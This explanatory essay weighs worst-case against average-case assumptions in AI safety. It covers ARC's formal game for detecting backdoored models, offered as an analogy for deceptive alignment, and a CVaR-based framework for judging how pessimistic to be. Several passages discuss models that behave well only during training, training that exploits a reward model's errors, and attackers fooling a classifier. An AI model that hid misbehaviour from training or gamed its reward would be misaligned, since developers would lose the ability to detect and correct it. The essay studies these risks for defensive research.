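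The stories still have to be consistent. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating its atoms, which defeats a method meant to find models people can understand. Christiano noticed that the story was impossible as told, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. He dropped that version, but a less extreme one still defeated the method. If every method he can think of fails, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.

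The result therefore depends on which stories count as plausible. A computer scientist can write down the exact network of roads on which a route-finding algorithm is slow, but nobody can specify a story about the world in full. Christiano acknowledges this difference and thinks it is mostly one of degree. It still makes his method less conclusive than a proof, because researchers who disagree about plausibility will reject different proposals.

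Assuming the worst case can also lead researchers to reject something useful, because a training method with one plausible failure story might work well on every system that anyone builds. The approach is therefore better suited to choosing research problems than to deciding which of today's methods a company should use. Christiano wants theoretical and practical work to go on in parallel, and expects the practical work eventually to be far larger.

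### An adversary assumed for the sake of a theorem

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formalizes one such problem mathematically. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains the motive. Training on human feedback improves average performance on familiar inputs but gives no good guarantee about the worst case, and a model that could tell whether it was in training might behave well only during training.

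They study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every model in the game answers 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary model from some class of models.
2. A trigger is one input, drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class. It must answer differently from the first on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
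4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the ordinary model with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole model and can also request random inputs with that model's answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where d is the VC dimension of the class and Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". For a class with a VC dimension of a million, the defender can be confident of winning only if the two models differ on far fewer than one input in a million.

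A defender with realistic computing limits does much worse. If the defender must run in polynomial time and the attacker can use any polynomial-size circuit, then under certain cryptographic assumptions the defender can't do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the game models the training process as an adversary, although a deceptive model would come from ordinary training, which has no such attacker. The attacker chooses even the ordinary model and the inputs, because the researchers didn't want to rely on assumptions about either, but the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would find two models that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ, and no defender could do better than random guessing. According to ARC, an unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular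 constraint may be unrealistic.

The constraint matters a great deal when applying the theorem to deceptive models. If such a model differed from an honest one on many training inputs, training would probably remove the difference, so it is reasonable to expect a small ε. The first result then implies that detection should be possible in principle. But the defence in the proof exploits the random choice of trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. ARC therefore doubts that the defence would work against such a model.

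The negative result rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit of that kind, so a defence has to use something more. One candidate is information about how the model was trained. In the game, the attacker's construction depends on a secret key, and a defender with the key could detect the backdoor easily. Developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them in a similar way. The result also doesn't imply that detection will fail in practice, since nobody expects ordinary training to produce the attacker's cryptographic construction.

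### What worst-case planning costs

Assuming an adversary that doesn't exist may waste some months of a researcher's time, and it may lead a company to build a slower or more limited product. The sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue illustrates this trade-off. The investor's company is building drones that buy and sell goods, and the professional, a fictional character, estimates that making the system secure would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. She also says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a more popular operating system, can do, because its developers can't review that much code so carefully.

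The same character accepts that all this isn't worth doing for some products. If a program isn't connected to the internet, has few users, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone, it is probably better to fix bugs as they appear. She adds that recognising such a program takes some security mindset, since a harmless-looking one might corrupt a company's records for a month before anyone noticed.

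Planning only by the worst case also provides no way to rank precautions, because making a disaster a billion times rarer does not change the worst case.

### Is the worst case too hard or too easy?

One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that worst-case assumptions are at least simple to think about, since theorists often prove worst-case results long before average-case ones. Steinhardt replied that this depends on the field, because in machine learning the no-free-lunch theorem usually makes worst-case problems impossible to solve. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of one version of the theorem, in which every learning algorithm that sorts inputs into two classes fails on some distribution.

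An adversary who is free to choose the labels can defeat any learner. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner is given the labels of 50. Whatever it predicts for the other 50, the adversary can choose the opposite labels, making every prediction wrong without contradicting the labels the learner was given.

Christiano answered that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but low regret is achievable. For example, even if an adversary makes every headline fail, the news site can be guaranteed to do almost as well as if it had always shown its best single headline. Christiano hoped that keeping a robot from deliberately murdering its owner would be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, though he said it remained to be seen whether this was feasible.

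This goal differs from accurate prediction in a helpful way, because a robot that does nothing satisfies it in every environment. The difficulty is satisfying it while the robot does useful work. Low regret is not enough, because regret compares total losses over many rounds and can stay low despite occasional mistakes.

David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the theorem. As *what are the no free lunch theorems* quotes him, he considers worst-case problems "so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search already counts as optimal. Steinhardt replied that the best worst case may still be unacceptably bad, and Dalrymple agreed. They had been discussing two different tasks:

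optimise the worst case: choose θ to minimise [ max over x of loss(θ, x) ]

make it acceptable: find θ such that loss(θ, x) ≤ t for every x

Here t is the largest acceptable loss. In the example with 100 inputs, any fixed set of predictions can be wrong on all 50 unseen inputs, so all sets tie for the best worst case and the first task is trivial. If t is five errors, the second task is impossible. A system that does succeed at the second task also has an acceptable average loss, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

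Safety usually requires the second task. Proving that a design has the best possible worst case doesn't by itself show that anyone should use it.

Steinhardt advises care in choosing which parts of a problem to treat as worst-case. He isn't against worst-case assumptions, which were the subject of his doctoral thesis, but he thinks they make problems much harder and expects most of them to make a problem impossible. In one of his papers, he made a few statistical assumptions and treated everything else as worst-case. He reports that the method was too brittle in practice because those assumptions weren't reasonable. Limiting the adversary can therefore make a problem solvable, but the solution then depends on whether the limit is realistic.

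On this basis, he predicted that Redwood Research's project, which became the injury classifier, would not achieve full robustness with the techniques of the time. He expected that even a restricted adversary would defeat any model that kept its accuracy, though he thought the attempt would be instructive. The published results fit this fairly well, since attackers still fooled the final classifier in under an hour on average.

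Smoothed analysis, adversarial training for image classifiers, and the two-level approach to planning systems each limit the adversary to one part of the problem.

### Between the average and the worst

Another compromise is to assume the adversary's selection strength is at most n and plan for the CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1/n of outcomes. This equals the ordinary average when n = 1 and approaches the worst case as n grows.

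Suppose a company can choose between two systems. System A costs 0.99 per use, except that one use in 10,000 costs 100. System B always costs 1.5. For A, the highest expected cost under selection of strength n is

0.99 × (1 − n/10,000) + 100 × n/10,000 ≈ 0.99 + 0.0099 × n

for n up to 10,000. This gives:

| Selection strength n | Highest expected cost of A | Cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
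| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | A |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.50 | A |
| 52 | 1.50 | 1.50 | About equal |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.50 | B |
| 1,000 | 10.89 | 1.50 | B |
| 10,000 or more | 100.00 | 1.50 | B |

B is better once n exceeds about 52. For example, the uses might be answers to a question, from which the company keeps the one a grader scores highest. If the company draws 16 answers, A is better however flawed the grader is. If it draws 64 and the costly answers always score highest, B is better. The company can therefore choose based on how many answers it will draw, without deciding whether the grader is an adversary.

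Engineers often use another measure between the average and the worst case, a high percentile. For instance, they might require 99% of a website's pages to load within a second. A commenter on Shlegeris's post thought that theorists neglect such measures. High percentiles are easy to estimate, but they don't reflect anything beyond the chosen percentile. System A's loss is 0.99 at both the 99th and the 99.9th percentile, so it would look better than B by either measure. CVaR includes the rare loss because it averages over the whole tail.

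The strength of selection may also vary from user to user. Suppose most people use system A normally but a few know how to trigger the costly failure every time. Then B is better if these attackers account for more than about 0.5% of uses:

0.995 × 1.00 + 0.005 × 100 ≈ 1.50

A company that expects one attack in a million uses should keep A, even though each attack succeeds. A commenter defending the security mindset argued similarly that it requires realistic probabilities, not worst-case assumptions, and that these probabilities have to allow for the chance that someone will try to make an unlikely event happen.

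All these choices are cases of distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a system by its highest expected loss over a set of distributions:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of [ average loss(θ, x) for x drawn from Q ]

If the set U contains only the base distribution, this is average-case planning. If U contains every distribution, the maximum is the loss on the worst single input. If U contains all distributions with selection strength at most n, the maximum is the CVaR.

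One can also define U by a limit on KL divergence, but such a limit allows a much higher rate of rare failures than best-of-n does at the same nominal divergence. Best-of-52 has a nominal divergence of nearly 3 nats here, but a divergence of only about 0.015 nats is enough to raise system A's failure rate to 0.5%, the point at which B becomes preferable. Calling a system "robust" therefore means very little without specifying which distributions are in U and why.

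### Five questions in order

A developer can decide how pessimistic to be about a system by asking what is selected, by what score, how strongly, whether the selector adapts, and whether failure can be undone. Asking in this order saves work, because a developer who finds that selection is neutral can skip to the last question, and one who finds that it is too weak to make a rare failure likely has little need to ask whether the selector adapts.

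Three examples are a language model in training against a reward model, a chatbot open to the public, and a search over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size that developers fix before training. In the example search, the developers pick 200 sets of hyperparameter values at random, train a model with each, and keep the one with the best validation score.

| Question | Training against a reward model | Public chatbot | Hyperparameter search |
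|---|---|---|---|
| What is selected? | The language model's parameters, and so its answers | Prompts | One of 200 trained models |
| By what score? | The reward model's rating, a flawed proxy | Usefulness to most users, a harmful answer to some | Accuracy on examples kept back from training |
| How strongly? | No useful limit from the number of steps | Almost without limit, since attackers can reuse a prompt that works | By a factor of at most 200 |
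| Does the selector adapt? | It follows the reward, but doesn't model the developers' defences | Yes | No |
| Can failure be undone? | Usually, before release | Sometimes | Yes, by training again |

For the language model in training, the developers should plan as if training will exploit the reward model's errors, at least those it can reach by gradual improvement. They should track progress with a measure that isn't used for training, and stop training when that measure and the reward diverge. They need not assume that the finished model is a schemer, which depends on how often training produces one. The answers in the table would change if the model came to understand its training and acted to influence it. The selector would then adapt, and the developers could no longer count on noticing a failure in time to undo it.

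The public chatbot needs different standards for different failures. Some of its users are strategic adversaries, so the company should expect them to find any failing prompt within their reach. Even so, it would be wasteful to require an acceptable worst case for spelling mistakes. If the chatbot gives a rude answer, the company can apologise and retrain, so the average failure rate is a sensible target. But if an answer helps someone build a weapon, fixing the model afterwards doesn't take the answer back. For failures like that, the company should require an acceptable worst case over everything its users can do, or keep the dangerous ability out of the product.

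An average-case assumption is enough for the hyperparameter search. With 10,000 validation examples, the uniform convergence bound gives 95% confidence that all 200 scores are within about 2.1 percentage points of the models' true accuracy. If one random setting in a million produces a model with some hidden fault, the search selects a faulty one at most 0.02% of the time. More caution would be needed if the developers used a learned grader instead of correct labels, because the search might favour models that exploit the grader's errors. It would also be needed if a hidden fault could do irreversible damage after release, because even 0.02% might then be too high.
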